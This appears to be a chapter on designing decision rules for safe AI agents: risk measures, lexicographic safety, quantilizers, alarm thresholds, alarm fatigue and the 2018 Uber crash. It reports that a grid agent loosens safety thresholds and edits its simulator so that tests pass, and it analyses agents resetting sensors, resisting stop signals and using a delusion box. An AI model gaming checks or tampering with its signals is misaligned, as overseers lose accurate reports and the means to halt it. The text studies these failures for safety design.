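The measure gives an explosion 100 times its usual weight, but only while explosions are rarer than 1%. Settings with a 2% and a 50% chance of an explosion both score 0, so the agent can't choose between them in an emergency. The agent also ignores any improvement outside the worst 1% of outcomes. The measure is also hard to estimate, since 10,000 simulated hot batches contain only about ten explosions.

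A related method limits how often a bad result may happen. In *Safety by Design* (2026), the actual cost, rather than the average cost, must stay below a threshold except with a small probability δ. If the designer sets δ at 1% per batch, running hot is allowed, because it causes an explosion only 0.1% of the time. This kind of limit doesn't depend on how bad the rare failures are.

### Putting safety strictly first

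An owner who won't accept any added risk for any gain in output needs a lexicographic ordering, because such preferences violate continuity. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences satisfying the other three axioms still have utilities, but each utility may be a list of numbers in which later entries only break ties.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows when two numbers are enough to represent an agent's preferences. Its "Safety First" axiom ranks any lottery with a chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, below every lottery with none. A safe outcome gets (0, u), where u is its ordinary utility, and the unsafe outcome gets (−1, 0). A normal batch scores (0, 100) and a hot one averages (−0.001, 100.4). The agent rejects running hot because the first number is lower, without considering output.

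Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, with discounting, an agent of this kind always has a best policy that involves no random choices and works from every starting state. Constrained decision processes don't guarantee this. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) provides learning algorithms that provably converge to such policies. Some designers would give obedience to a stop signal the top priority because, as *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) points out, a single learned score can't guarantee that obedience outweighs the task.

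Real risks, however, are almost never exactly tied. If one setting has an estimated risk of 0.0010% and a slower one 0.0009%, the agent picks the slower one no matter how much output it loses, even if the difference is only an error in the estimates. It could even choose never to run the reactor, because that is the safest option. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits only objectives that can't be traded off, and that these may be uncommon in practice.

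If an agent ignores small differences in risk, its preferences can form a cycle. Suppose slow, medium and fast settings have risks of 0.001%, 0.002% and 0.003%, and the agent ignores differences below 0.0015 percentage points. It prefers medium to slow and fast to medium because the faster setting produces more, but it prefers slow to fast because slow is safer. Treating every risk below a fixed cutoff as equally safe avoids the cycle but lets the agent trade safety for output below the cutoff. Cutoffs also make learning harder. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, report that Bellman's equation doesn't apply to the existing methods and that agents trained with them sometimes fail to reach the goal.

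The table compares the remedies by the largest extra risk per batch that the agent would take for the half point.

| Design | Largest risk accepted per batch | Chance of an explosion over 1,000 such batches |
|---|---|---|
| Original scale | 0.5% | 99% |
| Explosion set at −1,000 | 0.045% | 37% |
| Average of the worst 1% | 0.005% | 5% |
| Limit of 1% in total, shared evenly | 0.001% | 1% |
| Safety strictly first | 0 | 0 |

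### Unbounded utilities and tiny probabilities

A very large utility can distort decisions in the other direction. Suppose the agent assigns a one-in-a-billion chance to an untested catalyst producing a material worth 10¹² points. That chance adds 1,000 points to the expected utility, so the agent would try the catalyst even if the reactor were certain to explode in every other case. A one-in-a-trillion chance would add only 1 point, so the decision depends on a probability that nobody can estimate well enough.

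If utilities have no upper limit, some possible prize is always large enough to make the agent trade safety away. Expected utility can even be infinite, as in a game where a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins 2ⁿ points of utility if that happens on toss n. Each possible n adds 2ⁿ × 1/2ⁿ = 1 to the expected utility, and there are infinitely many. Every action with any chance of leading to this game has infinite expected utility, so the agent can't rank those actions.

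Bounding the utilities solves both problems. If the best and worst outcomes are 1,000 points apart, a one-in-a-billion chance can change an expected utility by at most a millionth of a point.

The drawback is that outcomes near a bound become almost equal in utility. Suppose the loss from n deaths is 1,000 × (1 − e^(−n/10)) points, which can never exceed 1,000. The loss is 999.95 points for a hundred deaths and 1,000 for a thousand. That difference is less than the half point gained from a hot batch, so in a disaster certain to kill a hundred people, the agent would accept 900 more deaths for slightly more output. A designer can raise the bound so that this happens only in larger disasters, but that gives tiny probabilities more influence again.

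### When the agent maximizes a proxy

All these remedies assume that the agent's numbers measure what the owner cares about. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies what happens when they don't. In the paper's model, a designer has a true reward for every outcome but can give the agent only a proxy. The agent knows exactly how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

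They define a catastrophe as a result whose true reward falls below a safety threshold set between two baselines. The first is the best true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. Such a policy is like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The second is the average true reward when a highly capable agent pursues an arbitrary goal, which they expect to be much worse.

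Their main theorem gives the least information about the true reward that the proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe:

bits ≥ (1/p) · [v · log₂(v/w) + (1 − v) · log₂((1 − v)/(1 − w))].

Here v is the safety threshold, and w is the average true reward from pursuing an arbitrary goal plus half its standard deviation. The probability that a capable agent can bring about any particular outcome is at most p. The factor 1/p appears because the agent may be unable to reach a given safe outcome, so the proxy must also identify alternatives.

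Marklund and colleagues give the example of an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid, with a proxy reward that counts outages and simulation tests passed. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer could forbid both tricks once they were known, but there are too many others to list in advance. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes of data, and that a safe proxy might need millions or billions of such descriptions.

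The size of the bound depends on numbers that nobody has measured. If v is 0.5, w is 0.01 and p is one in a million, the formula gives 2.3 million bits, or about 300 kilobytes, which is a small data set. The bound reaches terabytes only if w is extremely close to 0, as it would be if nearly every possible outcome were as worthless as random noise on a screen.

The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one explosion is bad learns nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by letting all the outcomes in a group share a reward. Here p is the chance that the agent can reach the group. They argue that this barely helps if similar outcomes tend to be reachable together. That condition is plausible for narrow groups but not for one as broad as "batch finished, vessel intact". If a group contains a million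 outcomes, each independently reachable with a one-in-a-million chance, the agent can reach at least one of them about 63% of the time. The factor 1/p then falls from a million to about 1.6.

Finally, the agent in the model optimizes perfectly for a reward that never changes. The researchers note that developers usually train a system for a limited time and then freeze it, and that a frozen system doesn't explicitly optimize anything once in use. They leave open the question of when frozen systems are safe.

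Their remedy is to limit the optimization. The agent chooses a probability for each policy to maximize

λ × expected proxy reward − distance from the harmless baseline,

where λ is the optimization pressure. They prove that even if the proxy may contain very little information, some proxy and some λ above 0 do better than the baseline, provided that the baseline policies sometimes differ in true reward. They call this "Goldilocks' Law". In practice, developers penalize a model for moving away from its starting point or stop training early. Marklund and colleagues also suggest updating the proxy as the agent works, which their theorems don't cover.

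The law guarantees that a suitable λ exists but gives no way to find it, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can locate in advance the point where optimization becomes harmful. With language models, a common method is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), true reward eventually fell as n increased. The researchers could find the best n because they had a second reward model to stand in for the true reward, which a plant designer wouldn't have.

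Two papers help explain the decline. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), the method fails when the proxy is accurate only for typical answers, and the paper proposes lowering the scores of answers whose proxy scores are uncertain. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that the effect of proxy errors grows exponentially as developers weaken the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point.

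### Choosing at random from the good actions

A *quantilizer* limits optimization with a numerical guarantee. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes it. The designer starts with a distribution of ordinary actions, such as what human operators do. The agent ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q, with probability proportional to how common each action is in the distribution.

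With q at 10%, no action can become more than ten times as likely as it was among the operators. The expected hidden harm is therefore at most ten times what it was for the operators, provided that no action has negative hidden harm. With q at 1%, the limit is a hundred times.

Suppose operators choose each of 1,000 actions equally often, and the actions' measured utilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The top-ranked action disables an alarm and does 1,000 units of harm that its measured utility leaves out.

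| Agent | Chance of disabling the alarm | Measured utility | Expected hidden cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates the operators | 0.1% | 50 | 1 | 49 |
| Quantilizer, top 10% | 1% | 95 | 10 | 85 |
| Quantilizer, top 1% | 10% | 99.5 | 100 | −0.5 |
| Maximizer | 100% | 100 | 1,000 | −900 |

The best fraction here is about 14%, but a designer would have to know the hidden cost to work that out. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises this objection and the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. It warns that making the fraction smaller can seem to improve performance until the agent suddenly fails.

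The guarantee depends on how safe the ordinary behavior is. If operators run the reactor hot in 2% of batches, a 10% quantilizer may do so in up to 20%, which raises the chance of an explosion over 1,000 batches from 2% to as much as 18%. MIRI notes that quantilizers also do badly when they make repeated choices. If the agent quantilizes each step separately, a harmful three-step plan can become 1,000 times as likely.

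In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) worked out when the guarantee holds. The proxy may overstate how good an action is, but there must be a limit on how much it understates this. If neither the understatement nor hidden harm is limited, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately bad proxies. Agents that maximized the proxy exploited it every time. In the pinball game, for instance, the agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it kept scoring. Quantilizers earned more true reward than the maximizers in all three tasks, but they clearly beat imitation in only one, a hopping robot, and did somewhat worse in the other two. The theory predicted the reverse, since only the pinball task met the conditions for the guarantee.

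### Rewarding a range instead of a maximum

Sometimes the owner doesn't need extra output. A *target-range* utility function assigns the maximum utility anywhere inside a range and less outside it. If a normal batch already meets the order, a hot batch is worth 100 instead of 100.5, and the hot setting's expected utility is 99.9, lower than the normal setting's 100. The owner gives up any benefit from extra output. The agent may also take extreme measures to make sure it stays within the range, because it is still maximizing expected utility.

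*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) also removes that incentive. The designer specifies a set of acceptable expected totals for several measures, such as output and energy use. The agent then uses safety and performance criteria to choose among plans whose expected totals fall within that set.

Language models can understand a target range and still fail to keep to it. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini could keep a level near a target while random changes pushed it up and down. The model earned 1 point for each unit it added, but when the level was more than 10 units from the target, it lost 10 points per unit of distance. Each model did ten runs of 100 steps on each task.

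Both models mostly succeeded at controlling one level, but with two independent levels they often managed for a while and then pushed one far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini added increasing amounts at almost every step, until the level was nearly 11,000 units above a target of 100. By then it was losing over 100,000 points per step to gain about 300. In another task, the models divided ten units per step between two totals. Each total had diminishing returns, and imbalance carried a penalty. Claude 3.5 Haiku finished one run with totals of 1,076 and 154. A hint that balance would score better improved the results but didn't prevent all the failures.

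A bad proxy can't explain these results, because the models saw each reward separately and the desired behavior also scored highest. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have been copying their own recent actions or defaulting to maximizing, but they didn't test either explanation. They found the failures by reading the logs and reported no overall failure rate. Both models are small and old by 2026 standards, so a designer should repeat the test on the model that will run the plant, with several targets and at least a hundred steps.

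## Deciding when a warning should trigger action

An agent that never trades safety for output still has to decide what to do when an alarm goes off. If the danger is rare, most alarms are false, and reacting to a false one lowers utility. Acting is better once the probability of danger passes a threshold, which a designer can calculate from the utilities already assigned to the outcomes. The threshold also depends on whether the response still works and, if the agent only gives warnings, on whether people heed them.

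### The threshold probability

Let C be the utility lost by acting when there is no danger, and B the loss that acting avoids when there is. If the probability of danger is p, acting gains pB on average and loses (1 − p)C. Acting is therefore better when

p > C / (C + B).

The right-hand side is the *threshold probability*. At the reactor, a needless shutdown loses 100 − 99 = 1 point, and a shutdown during a runaway saves 99 − 0 = 99 points. The threshold is therefore 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. The owner accepted this risk by valuing a shutdown at 99, so an owner who dislikes the threshold should reconsider that value.

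Motro, Ghosh and Bhat (2017), in *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection*, derive the same formula for cars. If missing a collision is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should sound an alarm when the probability of a collision exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. They also show that if the estimated probability is within ε of the true one, the extra expected loss is at most ε(C + B), because the agent chooses wrongly only near the threshold, where the two actions are almost equally good. At the reactor, an error of half a percentage point loses at most 0.005 × 100 = 0.5 points per check. If an explosion scored −10,000, the same error could lose about 50 points, so the agent needs more accurate probabilities when the possible disaster is worse.

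An engineer can also use the threshold to set the trip point on a sensor that shows a number instead of "high" or "normal". Before any reading, the odds of a runaway are 1 to 999, and they must reach 1 to 99 before a shutdown is worthwhile. A reading should therefore trigger a shutdown if it is at least 999/99, or about 10, times as common in runaways as in safe checks. The reactor's high reading is 47.5 times as common, well above 10.

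### Counting alarms over 1,000 checks

On average, the reactor has one runaway per 1,000 checks. The table compares several rules with the policy of always continuing, assuming that the two sensors are independent and that a shutdown always works.

| Shut down when | Needless shutdowns | Runaways caught | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor reads high | 20.0 | 0.95 | 74 |
| Either of two sensors reads high | 39.6 | 0.998 | 59 |
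| Both sensors read high | 0.4 | 0.90 | 89 |
| A perfect sensor reads high | 0 | 1 | 99 |

With one sensor, the agent saves 0.95 × 99 = 94 points by catching runaways and loses 20 through needless shutdowns, for a net gain of 74. Requiring two high readings raises the gain to 89, if there is time to take the second. By the earlier calculation, waiting for it is not worthwhile if the chance of an explosion during the delay exceeds about 17%.

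Requiring two high readings also makes the agent miss about one runaway in ten instead of one in twenty, which nearly doubles the number of explosions. On the owner's scale, avoiding almost 20 shutdowns per 1,000 checks is worth more than preventing the additional 0.05 explosions. But an owner who has set a separate limit on explosions may have to keep the single-sensor rule or buy a better sensor.

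Following the single-sensor rule is right even though it produces about 21 false alarms for every real one, because the 21 needless shutdowns lose 21 points in total and the one that stops a runaway saves 99. The rule would remain worthwhile with up to 99 false alarms for every real one.

How rare the danger is matters as much as how good the sensor is. Suppose engineers improve the cooling so that runaways occur at 0.02% of checks instead of 0.1%. The sensor's error rates stay the same, but a high reading now means only a 0.9% chance of a runaway, just below the threshold. The agent should carry on after a single high reading, because if it still shut down each time, it would lose slightly more through needless shutdowns than it saved by catching runaways.

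People use "false-alarm rate" for two different quantities, and confusing them can cause serious mistakes. At the reactor, 2% of safe checks produce an alarm, but 95% of alarms are false. A supplier may quote the 2% figure even though operators find that nearly all their alarms are false. Here, "false-alarm rate" means the share of safe cases that produce an alarm.

### When people have to respond

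These calculations assume that the agent shuts the reactor down itself. If it can only warn an operator, the gain also depends on how often the operator acts. If the operator acts on a random half of the single-sensor warnings, the gain falls from 74 to 37.

Roulston and Smith, in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, study what happens when false alarms make people less willing to respond. In their version of the fable, sending six villagers out for an hour costs about $60, and a wolf would kill three sheep worth $600. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the probability of an attack is above 10%, even though up to 90% of his cries could then be false. But the villagers stopped responding when about two-thirds of his cries had been false.

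In the simplest version of their model, the share of people who obey a warning equals the probability at which forecasters issue it. If forecasters warn at 30%, for example, 30% of people respond. Let w be the warning threshold and c the cost of responding divided by the loss from an unprotected disaster. If all forecast probabilities are equally common, the average cost, as a fraction of that loss, is

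J = 1/2 + c·w(1 − w) − w(1 − w²)/2.

A higher threshold means fewer warnings but more people acting on each one. When c is close to zero, the best threshold is w = 1/√3, or about 58%. If c is 0.01, as at the reactor, forecasters who warn at 1% prevent only about 1% of the expected loss, because almost nobody acts on their warnings. Warning at 58% prevents 38%. If everyone obeyed, warning at 1% would prevent 98%, so even the best threshold recovers less than half of the benefit lost to distrust.

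In a more general version, the share of people who respond is w^λ, where a higher λ means less tolerance of false alarms. With c still at 0.01 and λ at about 0.2, the best threshold is about 30%. Raising the threshold from 1% to 30% increases the response rate from 40% to 79% and cuts the average cost by more than half. The saving is this large only if high forecast probabilities are fairly common. For rare events and a less tolerant public, Roulston and Smith found savings below 5%, because few forecasts reach a probability that people would heed.

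Runaways are rare, so a plant would probably gain little by raising the threshold alone. Better evidence should help more. Requiring two high readings raises the share of warnings that are real from 4.5% to 69%, so operators have much better reason to respond.

*Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* reports that devices in adult intensive care produce about 820 alarms per patient per day, and cites earlier findings that over 80% of alarms need no clinical action. The resulting loss of sensitivity to alarms, called *alarm fatigue*, can lead staff to respond late or not at all.

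Estimates of the share of useful alarms vary widely. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites one study that classified 70.8% of alarms as valid and another that found only 16.9% properly triggered. Different definitions probably explain some of the gap, since an alarm can correctly signal a brief dip in oxygen that needs no treatment. A designer comparing such figures needs to know whether "false" means a wrong measurement or an unnecessary interruption.

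In a survey cited by *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, 93% of nurses reported that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. Observers in *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* judged 38.9% of nurses' responses effective before the nurses received a training manual and 46.9% afterwards. An effective response meant checking the alarm, interpreting the signs, and either dealing with the cause or telling a doctor.

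These figures don't show how much of the problem false alarms cause, because heavy workloads also delay responses. They also don't show how quickly compliance falls as the share of false alarms rises, which the cry-wolf model depends on. Roulston and Smith describe this relationship as poorly understood and add that people may also copy their neighbors or react to recent false alarms. A designer should therefore measure how often operators respond at the plant in question, and measure again after changing the alarm.

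### What the response can still achieve

A correct warning has no value if it comes too late to prevent the harm. Suppose a shutdown stops a runaway only with probability e. The loss it avoids is then 99e on average, and the threshold becomes

p > 1 / (1 + 99e).

If e is 50%, the threshold rises from 1% to 2%, and if e is 10%, it rises to 9%. After one high reading, when the chance of a runaway is 4.5%, shutting down is worthwhile only if it has at least a 21% chance of working. The agent needs stronger evidence when a shutdown is less likely to work, because a needless shutdown still loses a full point.

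*Fire Now, Fire Later* (Fahrenkrog-Petersen, Tax and colleagues, 2019) presents a cost model for deciding when to act on warnings in business processes. One example is the Dutch agency that pays unemployment benefits, where some recipients find work without reporting it and the agency can't always recover the overpayments. Investigating early saves more money, but waiting gives the agency more evidence. The model includes the cost of investigating, any further cost if the investigation proves unnecessary, and how much of the loss the agency can still prevent. In tests on records of real processes, changing the alarm threshold as a case progressed could reduce the net cost. Waiting briefly before acting on an alarm could also reduce it, because some predictions were unstable.

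The model also allows different alarms to trigger different responses. Suppose extra cooling at the reactor loses 0.1 points and stops half of all runaways. Cooling is then the best action when the probability of a runaway is between 0.2% and 1.8%, and a shutdown is best above that. Adding a response that loses few points makes it worthwhile to act on weaker evidence and also raises the probability needed for a shutdown.

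In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested how an alarm's value depends on the available response. Two AI models controlled simulated robot arms by turning camera images and written instructions into movements. Other programs monitored the robots and raised an alarm when an attempt seemed likely to fail. The researchers measured whether acting on the alarms made the work cheaper, whereas developers usually judge such monitors by how well they separate failures from successes.

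They recorded 1,562 attempts, including 262 failures, and saved the complete state of the simulation every eight or ten steps. They then returned to a saved state and ran the attempt forward many times with small random variations. In some runs the robot continued. In others it followed a fixed recovery routine, in which it paused, sometimes lowered its arm and released the object, and backed away before trying again. This produced 128,340 simulated branches.

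The results depended heavily on the responses available to the robot. In the main test of one model, the robot failed 66 times. If it could only continue, 14 of these failures had any saved point from which the estimated chance of success was at least 50%. With the recovery routine as an alternative, the number rose to 34. But in some other tests the same routine reduced the number of recoverable failures, in one case from 51 to 41. The urgency of an alarm therefore doesn't depend only on the robot's condition, because the remaining chance of success also depends on what the robot can do next.

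Many alarms came too late. In the 14 failures that the robot could have recovered from by continuing, the last chance to recover typically came at step 44 of 220. One monitor, which raises an alarm when the robot's hand has barely moved for some time, gave its alarms in failed attempts at step 133 on average. But late alarms don't prove that a monitor is bad. The last chance often passed so early that alarms at random times would also have missed it in about 73% of recoverable failures.

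Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues then worked out when an alarm should make the robot stop, reset and start again. The highest false-alarm rate at which stopping is still worthwhile is

f* = p/(1 − p) · d · c(T − t) / (Δ + K).

Here p is the share of attempts that fail, d is the share of failures that trigger an alarm, and c is the cost of one step. A failed attempt normally lasts T steps and the alarm comes at step t, so stopping at the alarm saves time worth c(T − t). The bottom line of the formula is the cost of interrupting an attempt that would have succeeded. K is the expected cost of completing the task from a fresh start, and Δ is the cost of the reset minus the cost of the time the robot would have spent finishing the interrupted attempt.

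The monitor that watches the robot's hand detected 87.9% of failures, which occurred in 13.7% of attempts. Each detected failure saved time worth about 0.09 resets, while each needless reset caused a loss equal to about 1.24 resets. With these values, the formula gives a break-even false-alarm rate of 1.01%. The actual rate was 7.25%, so acting on the alarms increased the loss per completed task by 0.0835 resets.

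The same figures can be put into the threshold formula and compared with the reactor's.

| | Reactor, one high reading | Robot, hand-movement alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of needless action | 1 point | 1.24 resets |
| Loss avoided by justified action | 99 points | 0.09 resets |
| Threshold probability | 1% | 93% |
| Share of alarms that are real | 4.5% | 66% |
| Better choice | Act | Ignore the alarm |

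The robot should have ignored its alarms, even though they were right far more often than the reactor's. A failed attempt ends in a reset anyway, so stopping early saves only a little time. Even if a detector spotted every failure at the first step, acting on its alarms would be worthwhile only if its false-alarm rate were no higher than 2.0–3.3%.

In the main tests, none of the real monitors reliably did better than never intervening, although the usual measures of detection and timing favored them in 61 of 75 comparisons. Using the recovery routine instead of a reset cut the loss from acting on the alarms by a factor of 3 to 13, but the results still didn't establish a benefit. In tests with weaker robots, which failed more often, one monitor reduced losses in three of six cases. This fits the formula, which allows more false alarms when the failure rate is higher.

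Every failed attempt in the experiment ran out of time, and none caused damage or injury. The researchers also chose a value for the loss from a reset instead of measuring it. If failures also damaged equipment, stopping early would avoid a larger loss, so more false alarms would be acceptable. A designer can still use the method by substituting the real machine's losses and failure rates.

### Thresholds and false-alarm budgets

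Many designers first set a limit on false alarms, such as "no more than 2% of safe cases may trigger an alarm", and then catch as many dangers as they can within it. This is the Neyman–Pearson approach in statistics. In *A State-Space Approach to Optimal Level-Crossing Prediction for Linear Gaussian Processes*, Martin (2010) uses a related version that fixes the share of dangers to detect and minimizes false alarms. The best rule is again to give an alarm when the probability of the event exceeds a threshold, but the threshold comes from the chosen rate instead of from utilities.

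A budget can therefore conflict with the owner's utilities. With one sensor and a budget of 1%, the reactor's agent could act on only half of its high readings, which would cut the gain from 74 to 37. A fixed budget also doesn't adjust when the danger becomes more common. If a fault raised the chance of a runaway to 1%, one high and one normal reading from the two sensors would leave a 2.4% risk, so the agent should shut down if either sensor reads high. A budget of 0.1% would still make it wait until both did.

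In *Evidence of Absence*, Xu and Sankar (2026) use a budget to limit needless warnings from a system that alerts drivers to vehicles hidden around a blind corner, since people ignore a system that warns too often. Microphones on the car's roof pick up engine and tire noise before a camera can see the hidden vehicle. The researchers calibrated the alarm on some recordings and tested it on others.

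| Budget, as a share of safe time windows | False alarms per hour | Hidden vehicles detected | Average warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 107 | 88% | 1.69 seconds |
| 5% | 262 | 93% | 2.15 seconds |

Even allowing false alarms in only 1% of time windows produced 58 false alarms an hour, because an hour contains so many windows. Designers should convert percentages into alarms per hour or per shift before deciding what people can tolerate. The hourly figures are rough because the test included only about six minutes of recordings without a hazard, so each false alarm adds almost ten to the hourly rate.

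The choice of budget also implies a judgment about how much worse a missed warning is than a false one. Suppose a driver passes ten hidden vehicles an hour. Raising the budget from 2% to 5% would then add about 300 false alarms for each additional vehicle detected, which is worthwhile only if a missed warning is at least 300 times as bad as a false one. A designer who finds this ratio unreasonable should keep the smaller budget or improve the detector.

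The system worked when the listening car stood still. When the car was moving, the noise reduced detection at the 2% budget to 29%. The calibration carried over well to a junction the researchers had held out, but the sound classifier did much worse when they retrained it without recordings from that junction.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply a budget to the output of language models. As a model writes, another program repeatedly scores how safe or correct the text is, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers take n outputs that people or another model have labeled safe and find the highest one that satisfies

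n/(n + 1) · R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε,

where R is the share of those outputs that the monitor would flag and ε is the budget. With 99 safe outputs and a budget of 5%, for example, it may flag at most four. The extra 1/(n + 1) allows for the small sample. This keeps the false-alarm rate within the budget on average over possible calibration sets. A stricter version keeps it there with a chosen level of confidence, but it flags fewer unsafe outputs.

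The simple threshold performed about as well as more complicated methods. On mathematics problems, it flagged wrong solutions about halfway through, earlier than the alternatives, although one alternative caught more wrong solutions. Its success depended mainly on the scores. With a scorer trained for the task, it caught nearly all harmful outputs, but with a more general scorer it caught fewer than 80% of successful attacks in another set of conversations. With a budget of about 30%, it caught over 90% of errors when a dedicated scorer rated the mathematical steps, but only about 50% when it used the writing model's own confidence instead.

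The guarantee holds only if later outputs resemble the labeled ones. In the robot experiments, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set their monitors to a 5% false-alarm rate on one set of attempts, but one monitor averaged 26.5% on new attempts. A designer should therefore keep measuring the false-alarm rate after installation.

An expected-utility threshold is better when the designer has reliable figures for the outcomes' utilities, the sensor's error rates and the frequency of the danger, especially if that frequency changes. A false-alarm budget is better when nobody knows how often the danger occurs, as with attacks on a language model, or when people have limited attention for alarms. It is also easier to check, because measuring false alarms requires only safe cases, which are plentiful. Where both are possible, the designer can set the threshold from utilities and then count the resulting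 alarms. If there are too many for people to handle, the plant needs a better sensor or an automatic response. Penalizing the agent for each alarm instead could give it a reason to silence the sensor.

### The 2018 Uber crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, had a human operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Uber had programmed the system to wait one second before emergency braking because the company was worried about false alarms.

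The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was traveling at 44 mph. The system never recognized her as a pedestrian. It classified her at various times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was steadily crossing the road. Its design also did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

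| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The classification keeps changing, and the system predicts no collision |
| 1.5 | The system sees an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | It predicts a collision with a bicycle, can no longer steer around it, and begins the one-second wait |
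| 0.2 | The wait ends, an alert sounds, and the system plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel |
| 0 | The car hits the woman at 39 mph |

Uber called the wait "action suppression". According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company used it because the system might detect a hazard where none existed and make an unnecessary extreme maneuver. During the wait, the system was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. But the system did not alert the operator when the wait began.

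The operator had placed her phone at the bottom of the center console and looked down toward it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again 6 seconds before impact and back up about 1 second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the force of the impact.

Even after the wait, the system didn't brake hard. Uber had limited its braking to 7 meters per second squared, although the car could brake harder. The system braked up to that limit only if doing so could prevent a collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, without trying to make the impact less severe. Under this design, a collision at 39 mph counted as no worse than one at a much lower speed, so partly reducing the harm had no value.

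The wait served as a second reading, which is worth taking only if there is time to act on it. Here it took up 1 of the remaining 1.2 seconds. The system started the wait only when avoiding a collision required hard braking or an abrupt maneuver, which is when a delay is most dangerous. An immediate alert would have disturbed the ride far less than braking, so its threshold could have been much lower.

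Removing the wait alone would probably not have prevented the crash. Uber also limited the rate at which braking could increase to 5 meters per second cubed. At that rate, braking for 1.2 seconds would have reduced the speed by only about 8 mph. The system had lost far more time earlier, in the 4.4 seconds between detecting the woman and predicting a collision.

Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the death, but Uber's setup turned it off whenever the experimental system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

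The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators, and failure to guard against the inattention that automation encourages. Other contributing factors were that the pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona didn't oversee testing well enough.

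After the crash, Uber removed the wait and allowed emergency braking even when it could only reduce the force of an impact. It also kept Volvo's braking system on, put a second person in each car, and changed the software to retain an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than 4 seconds before the original time of impact and avoided the woman. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the wait, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so the result may not hold at the 45 mph it had allowed before.

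## Signals the agent has a reason to silence

The thresholds for acting on an alarm are right only if the alarm reflects the danger. An agent with access to the alarm may find it easier to change the reading than the reactor's state, and a badly written utility function can make changing the reading its best action. *Tampering* means changing a signal or its source without changing the state the signal is meant to report. An agent may also have a reason to tamper with a stop signal, because halting means giving up whatever it would have gained by continuing.

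### Scoring the display or the reactor

Suppose the sensor reads high, and the agent can now also reset it to normal and let the batch continue. One designer's utility function scores the display, with 100 for a normal reading, 0 for a high one and 99 for a shutdown. Another designer's utility function scores the state of the reactor.

| Action after a high reading | Utility function scores the display | Utility function scores the reactor |
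|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 95.5 |
| Shut down | 99 | 99 |
| Reset the sensor and continue | 100 | 95.5 |

The first agent resets the sensor. The second shuts down the reactor, because resetting the sensor would leave the chance of a runaway at 4.5%. The second agent uses the sensor only as evidence about the reactor.

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau made the general point in 2011 with an imaginary device called the *delusion box*, which lets an agent replace its observations with any others it chooses. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) sets out their argument. Let rewards run from 0 to 1, let P be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let r be the average reward it expects without using the box if the box does exist. Using the box is worth at least P, because the box, if it exists, gives a reward of 1 at every step. Not using it is worth at most rP + (1 − P). If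 r is 0.9, the agent uses the box once P exceeds 1/1.1, or about 91%. The agent can bring P as close to 1 as it needs to by exploring.

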